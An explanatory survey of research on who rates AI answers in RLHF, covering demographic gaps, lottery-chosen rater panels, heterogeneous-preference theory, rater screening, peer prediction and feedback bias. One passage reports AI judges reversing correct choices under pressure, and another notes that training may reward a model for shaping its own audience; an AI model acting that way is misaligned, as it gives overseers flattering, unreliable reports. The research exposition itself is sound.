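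Differences between raters may not carry over to the models trained on their ratings, so Ali and colleagues tested this separately. They used DPO to train copies of each of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the outputs from 0 to 1.

| Groups compared | Quality | Odds ratio between raters | Difference between the trained models |
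|---|---|---|---|
| Men, relative to women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 0.035 more toxic |
| Conservatives, relative to liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 0.049 less aware |
| Black, relative to White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 0.046 less aware |

These effects are statistically significant but small. The judge scored emotional awareness as yes or no, so an effect of 0.049 is about five answers in every 100. More surprisingly, conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the original answers, but models trained on their ratings showed less. In all three rows, the group that judged the original answers more leniently produced the model with the worse score. Lenient raters object to fewer answers, so their ratings may give a model less to correct.

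"Worse" here means rated worse by GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but a judge who shared the lenient group's standards might not have rated that group's model lower. Some groups of participants were also small, with only 208 conservatives and 46 people over 60, and the ratings covered only gender-related topics.

Raters within the same group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups, so a rater's group only weakly predicts any particular rating.

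### Keeping disagreement in the data

Ali and colleagues also tested different ways of handling disagreement among raters about an answer. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they trained on every rating and by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings of each answer. It fell by 0.158 with a majority vote, 0.146 with one rating picked at random, and 0.039 when they kept only the answers on which everyone agreed. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The gap between those two methods, 0.084, is more than twice the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings.

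They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The first conclusion seems right insofar as discarding ratings did harm, but it's less clear that minority views made the difference. Averaging leaves only one rating per answer, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The majority vote was also unusual because each answer had only about three raters choosing among five options. When all three chose differently, the researchers broke the tie at random, which is the same as picking a rater at random. Majority voting and random picking did about equally well. The unanimity rule was at a further disadvantage because it left fewer examples to train on. Toxicity scores also can't show whether raters in the minority would have preferred the resulting model.

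### Gaps in existing reward models

The experiments so far used models that the researchers had trained for the purpose. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, audited nine reward models that other developers had already published. They took pairs of answers from PRISM and counted how often each reward model preferred the answer that the participant had preferred. Then they compared the groups with the highest and lowest agreement:

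| Attribute | Gap between best- and worst-matched groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Religion | 8 to 16 |
| Ethnicity | 4 to 8 |
| Location | 3 to 8 |
| Gender | 1 to 6 |

The religion figures probably overstate the contrast with gender. Religion divides participants into many groups, some of them tiny, so the widest gap between groups will tend to be large by chance. The ethnicity gaps are harder to attribute to chance because they were statistically significant for all nine reward models. But participants in PRISM chose their own topics, so a reward model could match one group better partly because that group asked about topics the model handles well.

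Li and colleagues suspect that lopsided rater pools caused the gaps, since some regions have become centres of labelling work. They couldn't test this, because developers rarely document who supplied their ratings. Two reward models built on the same language model, but with different preference data, had religion gaps of about 15 and 10 points. This offers some support, since the preference data clearly matter, but two datasets can differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters.

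A developer could try to repair the reward model afterwards. Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o write answers from the viewpoints of different groups, then retrained two reward models to score these answers more equally. This reduced the average gap between groups from about 6 points to 3, but it also lowered the reward models' scores by between 3 and 11 points on each part of a standard test of their quality. Another weakness is that the answers reflect a language model's impression of each group, which may not match what its members would write.

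### Choosing a panel by lottery

The alternative is to balance the raters before training. Organisers of citizens' assemblies do something similar through sortition, which means choosing a panel by lottery, usually with quotas so that it resembles a population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied the idea to the 1,394 PRISM raters who had usable comparisons. Their method works as follows:

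1. Choose a target population, here adults in the United States, and look up its makeup on seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.
2. Turn each share into a quota with a tolerance of a tenth. If a group is 20% of the population, it must fill between 18% and 22% of the panel. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 members, so this group would get 27 to 31 seats.
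3. Set up a lottery over panels that meet the quotas. Many lotteries are possible, and an algorithm called LEXIMIN picks the one that gives the least likely rater the best possible chance of selection, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on. Raters with identical attributes get identical chances.
4. Calculate each rater's inclusion probability, which is the total probability of all the panels that contain that rater. These probabilities add up to 145, because every panel has 145 seats.
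5. Either draw one panel and train only on its members' ratings, or train on everyone's ratings and weight each rater by their inclusion probability.

Sana and colleagues call the two options in the last step Hard Panel and Soft Panel. Both also divide each rater's total contribution by the number of comparisons that rater supplied. Without this, someone who made 100 comparisons would have five times the influence of someone who made 20, so even a balanced panel could give the most weight to its busiest members.

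The two options have the same objective on average. Let Lᵢ be the model's average loss on rater i's comparisons, meaning how badly it fits that person's choices, and let πᵢ be the rater's inclusion probability. With k seats, the loss on a panel is the sum of its members' Lᵢ divided by k. Rater i is on the panel with probability πᵢ, so over many draws:

expected panel loss = (1/k) × sum over all raters of πᵢLᵢ

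The weights πᵢ add up to k, so the right-hand side is the weighted average loss across the pool. For example, suppose a pool contains two women, Ann and Beth, and one man, Carl, and a panel needs one woman and one man. Carl is always on the panel, and Ann and Beth each have a ½ chance of being on it. The two possible panels have losses of (L_Ann + L_Carl)/2 and (L_Beth + L_Carl)/2, which average to (½L_Ann + ½L_Beth + L_Carl)/2. This equals the weighted average loss across the pool when Ann, Beth and Carl have weights of ½, ½ and 1.

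The equality holds for the loss over many draws, but a developer would draw only one panel. If that panel happens to include Beth instead of Ann, the model learns nothing from Ann. Weighting doesn't depend on who is drawn, and it keeps every eligible rating. A single panel, however, is easier to explain to the public, and its members could meet and deliberate.

### Did balancing help?

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They judged the models against the 75-clause constitution from Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 adults, chosen to be broadly representative of the United States, had written and voted on it. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, and every model answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the answers to each question from best to worst five times, seeing them in a different random order each time. The table gives the results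 for the 8-billion-parameter models. A model's score is how many of the other four models it beat, on average.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted by inclusion probability | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
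| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the lottery panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time and the model trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time. The weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. The order in the table was the same at all three sizes. Some gaps grew with size, including the one between weighted and unweighted training, but the lottery panel's lead over the unweighted pool rose from 0.49 to 0.56 and then fell to 0.53.

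These results are encouraging for balanced pools, but balance may not explain all of the panel's advantage. Weighted training and panel training aim at the same average objective, so if balance explained the panel's success, weighting should have produced most of the gain, but it produced only about a seventh. Both small datasets also beat both large ones. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model went through its data about 20 times and the full-pool models went through theirs twice. Sana and colleagues noticed that the small datasets had changed their models more, so they retrained those models for fewer steps until the total change matched. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the panel's model still saw each comparison about 12 times. Training on several random groups of 145 raters, with no quotas, would show how much of the advantage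 comes from balance and how much from a small dataset or a lucky draw.

The modest gain from weighting may also come from removing the extra influence of raters who made more comparisons. The unweighted model didn't divide by each rater's number of comparisons, so the difference between 2.01 and 1.93 combines this change with demographic balancing.

A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested other panel sizes, other weights and a second preference dataset. It concludes that the correction is useful but depends on the dataset. A single panel worked best on PRISM, while weighting became more competitive when meeting the quotas would have meant discarding much higher-quality data. That seems sensible, because a developer with plenty of good ratings from every group can use a panel without losing much good data, but one whose best raters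 all come from the same few groups probably can't.

### What quotas miss

The quotas apply to one attribute at a time. Suppose half of a population are women and half are over 45. A panel of 50 younger women and 50 older men meets both quotas but contains no older women. Adding a quota for every combination quickly becomes impossible, because seven attributes with three categories each have 2,187 combinations and the actual panel has 145 seats.

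Demographic attributes are also a rough substitute for values. Sana and colleagues call quotas "imperfect proxies for values", and the low agreement that Ali and colleagues measured within groups supports this. Selection within a group makes the proxies worse. A retired Baptist who rates chatbots online for £9 an hour may be quite unlike other retired Baptists, and no quota on age, employment or religion will reveal the difference.

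Balancing a skewed pool also gives a few people a lot of influence. Suppose a pool has 90 women and 10 men, and a panel needs five of each. Each woman has a 5/90, or about 6%, chance of being picked, and each man has a 50% chance. If the developer instead keeps all 100 raters and weights their ratings so that women and men count equally as groups, one man's ratings count as much as nine women's. The usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 36, so the developer has paid 100 raters for roughly the precision of 36 equally weighted ones.

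PRISM's participants declare their own attributes, which is reasonable for a research survey but risky when those attributes determine who influences a model. If one of the 90 women registers as a man, her chance of being included rises from about 6% to 45% (5 places among 11 declared men). Anyone who wants to sway the model therefore has a reason to claim whichever identity is scarce. Checking the claims would mean collecting proof of people's religion or ethnicity, which many raters would rightly refuse to give.

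Someone also has to choose which population the panel should represent, since a lottery can't decide whose ratings should count. Sana and colleagues matched their panel to American adults, but they drew it from all of PRISM because there were too few American raters. Only 56 of the 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom, so a British Catholic could count toward the quota for American Catholics. The constitution used for judging was also American, so a model scores better on the test if it suits Americans. A company whose users live mostly in India would need different quotas and a different test.

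### Why the model needs to know who rated what

Even with a perfectly balanced pool, a developer still has to train one model for people who want different things. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study this case by dividing raters into types, each with its own reward for every answer. They treat the highest average reward across raters as the natural goal, and prove that no method can reliably rank answers by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

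Two imaginary populations show why. In one, everybody is almost indifferent between answers A and B and picks A 55% of the time. In the other, 60% of people pick A 90% of the time, and the other 40% pick it 2.5% of the time, so the overall vote for A is also 55% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap in the indifferent population is +0.20, in favour of A. In the divided population it is 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 3.66 = −0.15, in favour of B, because the minority's preference is so strong. A method that uses only the 55% figure will be wrong about which answer has the higher average reward in one of the populations.

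DPO and ordinary reward models follow the Borda count instead, and this can favour answers that hardly anyone loves. Shirali and colleagues give the example of three equally common types who are choosing the length of a summary:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

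Medium has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons against short and 50.3% against long, so Borda count puts it first. The Borda ranking can also depend on which answers the developer includes. In another example, the winner changes when a third answer goes from 2% of the sampled answers to 4%, and collecting more data doesn't fix this.

Knowing only which ratings came from the same person is enough to estimate how divided the raters are. If each rater compared A and B twice, 30% of the indifferent population would pick A both times (0.55 × 0.55). In the divided population, 49% would, because most people who pick A once would pick it again. In practice, nobody has to answer the same question twice, because a model can learn from different comparisons how well one of a rater's choices predicts another. Shirali and colleagues use this to estimate the variation among raters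 and add a correction to DPO. The result is approximate, but it requires only a pseudonymous account number for each rater, which is much less intrusive than the seven attributes needed for the lottery.

Exact learning is possible if a rater of every type judges every pair, but doing it with DPO can mean discarding most of the ratings. Their consistent version of DPO uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss of this general kind must ignore the rest. Suppose two of four types pick A 90% of the time and the other two pick it 10% of the time. All four agree in under 2% of cases, so the developer would pay for every rating and discard over 98% of them. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores uses all the ratings, but takes more computation and storage.

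This analysis assumes that people who choose more consistently care more. That is often plausible, but a person can be perfectly consistent about trivial formatting, and students who have never heard of the Pell Grant may rate answers about it inconsistently.

### The average or the worst-off group

Choosing a model by its average approval can leave some people badly served, even when the average is measured correctly. Kirk and colleagues simulated different sets of 100 Americans from PRISM choosing one model for everybody. All-White sets tended to pick a model that suited the population as a whole better than a representative set's choice did, but left non-White people worse off. Even the most popular model was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared among the opening answers.

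*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes protecting whichever group fares worst. It first shows how a single reward model fails small groups. If a group is a share s of the raters, the distance between the pooled reward model and the group's own is at least ε(1 − s)/(4D), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D limits the size of the numbers that describe an answer. The minimum error is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences. In a demonstration with GPT-2, most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. Standard RLHF produced very positive reviews and ignored length.

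Their remedy doesn't require anyone to declare a group. An algorithm called expectation-maximization alternates between matching raters to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each reward model to its raters. The language model then trains on this objective, where the penalty is the usual one for drifting from the starting model:

choose the model that maximises [the lowest expected reward of any group − β × penalty]

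A group's size has no effect on this objective once the algorithm has found the group. Suppose 90% of people belong to group X and 10% to group Y, and the model must give one of two answers:

| | Reward for X | Reward for Y | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6 |

Maximising the average selects A, and protecting the worst-off group selects B. The second rule would still select B if Y were one person in a million. Many people would find that hard to defend on a matter of taste, but they might find it easy to defend if A insulted or endangered that person. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way of combining preferences that takes less computation, notes that protecting the worst-off group requires several reward models and computationally demanding reinforcement learning, and that balancing competing objectives can make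 training unstable. The rule also gives groups a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

Shirali and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which is that comparisons show only the differences between a group's rewards. Adding 10 to both of Y's rewards in the table would therefore fit Y's choices equally well. Answer A would then give both groups 10, while B would give X 7 and Y 16, so the worst-off rule would switch to A. The average rule would still choose A, because both averages rise by the same amount. They conclude that only weighted sums of the groups' rewards, such as the average, give a stable answer from preference data alone.

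A developer can avoid the objection by fixing a common zero point, for instance by setting every group's reward for the starting model to zero. The rule then protects the group that gains least from training, which may not be the group the finished model serves worst.

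## How can a careless or false rater be told from one who disagrees?

Balancing a pool of raters helps only if the ratings express what the raters think. Some raters click at random to finish more tasks, some misread the instructions, and some hand the work to a chatbot. Developers therefore screen raters, mostly by looking for unexpected answers. Raters with unusual opinions also give unexpected answers, so a filter meant to catch carelessness can change whose views the model learns.

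### Questions with known answers

A gold question is a test item with a known answer, which the developer mixes in with ordinary items. Suppose a rater must get at least eight of ten two-choice gold questions right. Someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time, and someone who is right 95% of the time passes about 99% of the time. But a rater who reads only half the items and guesses the rest still passes about 45% of the time, so catching half-hearted work takes many more questions.

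Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a gold question for preference data should have a near-certain answer and look like an ordinary item. If careful people split 60 to 40 on a question, a "wrong" answer is weak evidence of low effort. If raters can tell that the question is a test, they can save their attention for it. Liu and colleagues also analysed a contract that pays a bonus to anyone who passes. Because raters choose their effort with the contract in mind, the company needs nearly four times as many gold questions to halve its loss from not seeing effort directly. In experiments on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, gold questions revealed raters' behaviour better than traditional attention checks did.

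Test questions need known answers, and on matters of preference these usually come from other raters. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) describes a project in which people judged which of two arguments was better. In later rounds, its test questions were pairs on which at least 90% of annotators had agreed. This rule protects a large minority, because a pair that 30% of raters see differently can't become a test question. But members of a group that makes up 5% of the pool can fail the test simply by disagreeing. The project also dropped raters with low agreement scores, then trained only on pairs with at least 70% agreement. That left about 9,100 of 14,000 pairs, so many disputed pairs were excluded anyway.

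### Agreement with other raters

Agreement scores don't require any known answers. The developer compares each rater with the others and removes those who match least often.

Suppose seven raters from one group and three from another label 100 answers as acceptable or harmful. Members of the same group always agree, but the two groups disagree on 20 answers. The majority calls 90 of the 100 answers acceptable, and the developer removes anyone who matches the majority less than 85% of the time. The table adds two careless raters for comparison.

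| Rater | Matches the majority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the larger group | 100% | Kept |
| Member of the smaller group | 80% | Removed |
| Someone who always clicks "acceptable" | 90% | Kept |
| Someone who clicks at random | 50% | Removed |

The filter removes all three members of the smaller group. The ten raters had split 7 to 3 on the disputed answers, but the remaining seven agree on all 100, so anyone who sees only the filtered data will conclude that the task was uncontroversial. The same filter would have kept a rater who never read an answer.

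Cohen's kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. It would therefore give a low score to a rater who always clicks "acceptable", but it can also give low scores to accurate raters. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) calculate that if 95% of items belong to one category, two raters who are each 90% accurate can score below zero.

Such a filter suits raters who stand in for the designers, as InstructGPT's did, but it discards the evidence needed when raters are supposed to show what a community thinks.

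In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested agreement filters on two real datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers from attention checks and other evidence. In one, 19 of the 123 people who rated the safety of chatbot conversations were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 crowd workers who answered questions about their working conditions were spammers. The researchers ranked raters with three common methods and removed the lowest-scoring ones step by step.

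The filters did best when they removed under 5% of raters, far fewer than the 15% to 19% who were spammers. When they removed more, the average ratings drifted away from those of the genuine raters. On the survey of crowd workers, no filter at any setting classified people more accurately than treating everyone as genuine. Most spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer instead of clicking randomly. Genuine raters were often the more varied group, although many filters are based on the opposite assumption. Two datasets can't show how spammers behave everywhere, but of the 22 that Fleisig and colleagues considered, only these two had the records they needed.

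Outsiders often can't check whether a project made this mistake. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. Only 19% of the tasks had any information about annotator training, and 34% had published guidelines. Papers that used people to evaluate models contained less information about quality control than papers that built datasets.

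### Estimating the truth and the errors together

Counting matches with the majority gives every rater the same weight, including the ones who are often wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for patient records, where doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their model estimates the true labels and each person's error rates from the same data. *SkillAggregation* (2024) lays out the procedure, which begins with rough starting values for the error rates and then alternates between two steps:

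1. For each item, use the current error rates to calculate how probable each possible true label is.
2. For each rater, use those probabilities to re-estimate how often they give each label when a particular label is true.

The computer alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating each rater's error rate until the estimates barely change. Raters who tend to match the estimated answers have more influence on the next estimate, which in turn affects everyone's estimated error rates.

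Passonneau and Carpenter work through one pass of the first step. There are two categories, and 20% of items belong to category 1. Three raters label an item 1, 1 and 2, and their estimated habits are as follows:

| | If the truth is 1 | If the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that rater A says 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that rater B says 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that rater C says 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
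| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

Category 2 has a probability of 0.0768 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 89%, although two of the three raters chose category 1. Raters A and B often say 1 by mistake, and C rarely says 2 unless it is true. Spammers, whose answers have nothing to do with the truth, don't change the result because their answers multiply both columns by the same number. Even a biased rater can be informative once the model has learned the bias. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the method can't separate truth from lies if too many raters deliberately give wrong answers.

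All of this assumes that each item has one true label. With the ten raters above, the majority's answers become the estimated truth, so the seven appear to be always right and the three appear to be wrong 20% of the time. Suppose the model allows the seven a 1% error rate and starts with equal odds for both labels. On a disputed answer, the odds in favour of the majority's label are then (0.99/0.01)⁷ × (0.2/0.8)³, or more than a trillion to one. The model has turned a 7 to 3 difference of opinion into near-certainty without removing any raters.

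The method also requires knowing which labels came from the same person. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the RLHF datasets available for analysis don't reliably include rater identifiers.

### One truth for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) still estimates raters' error rates but allows each group of raters its own true label. A rater then loses credibility for departing from their own group's answer rather than the majority's. In the example, all ten raters would look competent, and each of the 20 disputed answers would have two labels.

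In a simulation with 150 raters, a fifth of them from a minority, standard methods lost more of the minority's answers as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of those answers. Its estimates of each rater's competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a popular relative of the Dawid-Skene model. But each simulated group had a single opinion, as the method assumes. On real ratings, NUTMEG's labels improved predictions of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

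The views of small groups are still hard to recover. Five ratings per item were enough to recover a group's view with 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of the simulated raters, but the same accuracy took more than 15 when it made up 10%. The developer must also know who belongs to which group, or infer it from people's ratings. Inferring it again makes it hard to tell careless or false raters from those who disagree, because several spammers who always click the same button could look like a community with a shared view.

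Perspectivist models predict each person's own ratings instead of a shared truth. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 such algorithms on 46 datasets. The algorithms were less accurate for people who disagreed more with other raters. For example, if a model's typical error were 20 points on a 100-point scale for a rater with average disagreement, it would be about 25 for someone whose disagreement was one standard deviation higher. The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference to accuracy.

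Even methods built to preserve minority opinions serve people with common opinions better, and asking dissenters for more ratings may not fix this. Careless rating could also explain the gap, because people who click at random disagree with everyone too, and no algorithm can predict their ratings. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the datasets' creators to remove invalid ratings, so some of the "dissenters" may have been careless.

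### Asking the same person twice

A rater who disagrees with everyone else may still answer consistently. The developer can check this without reference to the majority by showing the rater the same item again later and comparing the two answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

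In existing datasets, some raters have given very different scores to the same or similar text. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. Across three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged equivalent, 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Some of those differences may be reasonable, since other people might not consider the prompts equivalent, and the average score for the reactor pair fell by 15 points between the two wordings.

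Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this has causes besides laziness. Drawing on decades of survey research, they say that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever stands out. They examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 involved no real preference and 14 a preference formed on the spot. A conscientious person can therefore rate a repeated item inconsistently because they have no real preference about it.

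To see how inconsistency affects results, they needed a measure that worked without exact repeats. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For every rater with at least five prompts in a theme, they then calculated:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

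A value near 1 means a rater's scores are as scattered within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median, and the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority's verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm.

PluriHarms reports that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of its 150 prompts. Its appendix suggests a smaller effect, listing 17 flipped prompts (about 11%) when only the consistent half of raters voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. The 18.6% looks like the two counts added together.

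The measure is also open to question. Within a privacy theme, a rater might sensibly give 5 to a question about choosing a password and 95 to a request to track a former partner. The measure counts that rater as inconsistent and a rater who gives 85 to everything in the theme as consistent, which may partly explain why the "consistent" raters seemed stricter. A developer who used this filter might discard the people who draw the finest distinctions and end up with a more restrictive model. Testing raters with exact repeats avoids this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by their measure would improve a reward model.

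Screening by background wouldn't help either. Age, education, politics and the other traits they examined explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

Some projects ask raters to explain their choices, partly in the hope that a good explanation shows real thought, but *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Fifty people on Prolific compared pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

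One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer's link with the morning star came from the planet Venus. The next page swapped in the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, as if the participant had chosen it, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Justifications for swapped choices were no shorter or quicker than those for real choices. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap choice blindness, and earlier experiments had found it with faces and moral opinions.

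Wu's result undermines the use of a fluent explanation as proof that the rater meant the choice, but it doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. People may have compared the answers carefully, clicked, and then stopped paying attention, and some of their justifications did match the answer they had originally chosen. The first click still counts in ordinary preference data, where nobody swaps the choice.

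Wu also reversed some of the labels in a training set to see whether a developer would notice. Reversing 10% lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers required reversing 16% of the labels for that model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the closest calls, where a rater's preference is likely to be weakest, did much more damage than reversing the clear ones.

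AI judges had a different weakness, which was changing their answers under pressure. When Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected, nine of them almost never accepted the claim. But when Wu described their choice correctly and then pressed them to change it, the typical model did so 91% of the time.

### Paying for honesty without knowing the answer

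Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to those of others. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 version, a rater's score is how often they agree with a colleague on shared items minus how often the two agree on unrelated items. Suppose two honest raters compare pairs of answers, each picks the left answer half the time, and they agree on 80% of shared items. On unrelated items they agree half the time by chance, so each scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Someone who always picks the left answer agrees with the colleague 50% of the time on both shared and unrelated items, and so scores 0.

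Peer prediction is vulnerable to collusion. If all the raters pick whichever answer is longer, they agree on every shared item but only half the time on unrelated ones, so each scores 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. They earn more than honest raters do, for less work. They may not need to talk to each other, since length is an obvious criterion to choose. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that this makes peer prediction worse than occasionally checking answers against a trusted source, which is what gold questions do.

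Peer prediction also rewards conformity when groups differ. If ten raters split seven to three on an answer, an honest rater in the minority matches two of the other nine but would match seven by copying the majority.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, is kinder to minorities. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share, so it pays well if it turns out to be more common than people expected. (The average is a geometric one, and raters earn a further reward for accurate predictions.) Suppose 30% of raters call an answer harmful but the average prediction was 20%:

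- "Harmful" earns ln(0.30 / 0.20) = +0.41.
- "Acceptable" earns ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13.

The theory relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who finds an answer harmful will expect that view to be more common than others predict, and so will expect a reward for reporting it. Prelec proved that honesty is then each rater's best strategy if everyone else is honest, the pool is large, and the raters start from the same background beliefs. Real raters may not share those beliefs, and few would understand the formula well enough to see why honesty is rewarded.

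Collusion defeats this method too. If 20 of 100 raters agree to call the answer harmful although they find it acceptable, the share for "harmful" rises to 50%. With the predictions unchanged, a rating of "harmful" now scores ln(0.50 / 0.20) = +0.92, so the 20 raters gain by lying.

### Answers written by AI

Raters can also give the work to a language model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. In a follow-up study the same year, the estimate was about 30% among workers given no instructions about AI use. It fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made it less convenient. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people on Prolific, and 34% admitted using a language model to help answer open-ended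 survey questions.

These figures are for writing tasks, where AI saves a lot of effort. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so raters may be less tempted to use AI, but a click also leaves much less to examine afterwards.

Survey answers can also come from a program rather than a person. Sean Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks over 6,000 trials. Models have improved considerably since then. The study did not measure how many survey respondents are AI.

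AI-written ratings are hard to detect with most of the tools developers rely on. A capable model will usually get gold questions right and can write a plausible reason for any choice. If several raters use the same model, their answers will also tend to match, which raises their agreement scores and their estimated competence under Dawid-Skene. An agreement filter could then keep the people who copied from a chatbot and remove the person who read both answers and disagreed. Verifying that each account belongs to a different person wouldn't prevent this, because a real person can still paste in a model's answer.

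## How can a model's own behaviour change who rates it?

Screening methods start from existing ratings. Once a model is in public use, its answers affect who rates it. An answer can prompt some people to leave a rating while others stay silent, and a bad model can make people stop using it. Training may also reward a model for changing its audience.

### Who bothers to click

Most chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and few users do. Suppose 1,000 people have a preference between answers A and B:

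| | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 900 |
| Share who respond | 20% | 1% |
| Votes in the data | 20 | 9 |

A wins with 69% of the votes, although only 10% of users prefer it. A reward model fitted to these votes would put A ahead by ln(20/9) = 0.80, whereas one fitted to the opinions of all 1,000 users would put it behind by ln(900/100) = 2.20. Statisticians call this voluntary-response bias. More data doesn't help, because ten million users with the same response rates would also give A 69%. A's odds among the votes equal its odds among users multiplied by the ratio of the response rates, here 1/9 × 20, so A wins whenever its supporters are more than nine times as likely to respond as B's. Everyone in the example is careful and honest, and an agreement filter would make the result worse by removing the people who voted for B.

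Response rates depend partly on what the model writes. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. Hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a conversation. The researchers counted every answer without a heart as a negative example. People rarely send a chatbot a heart after it refuses a request, and the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals.

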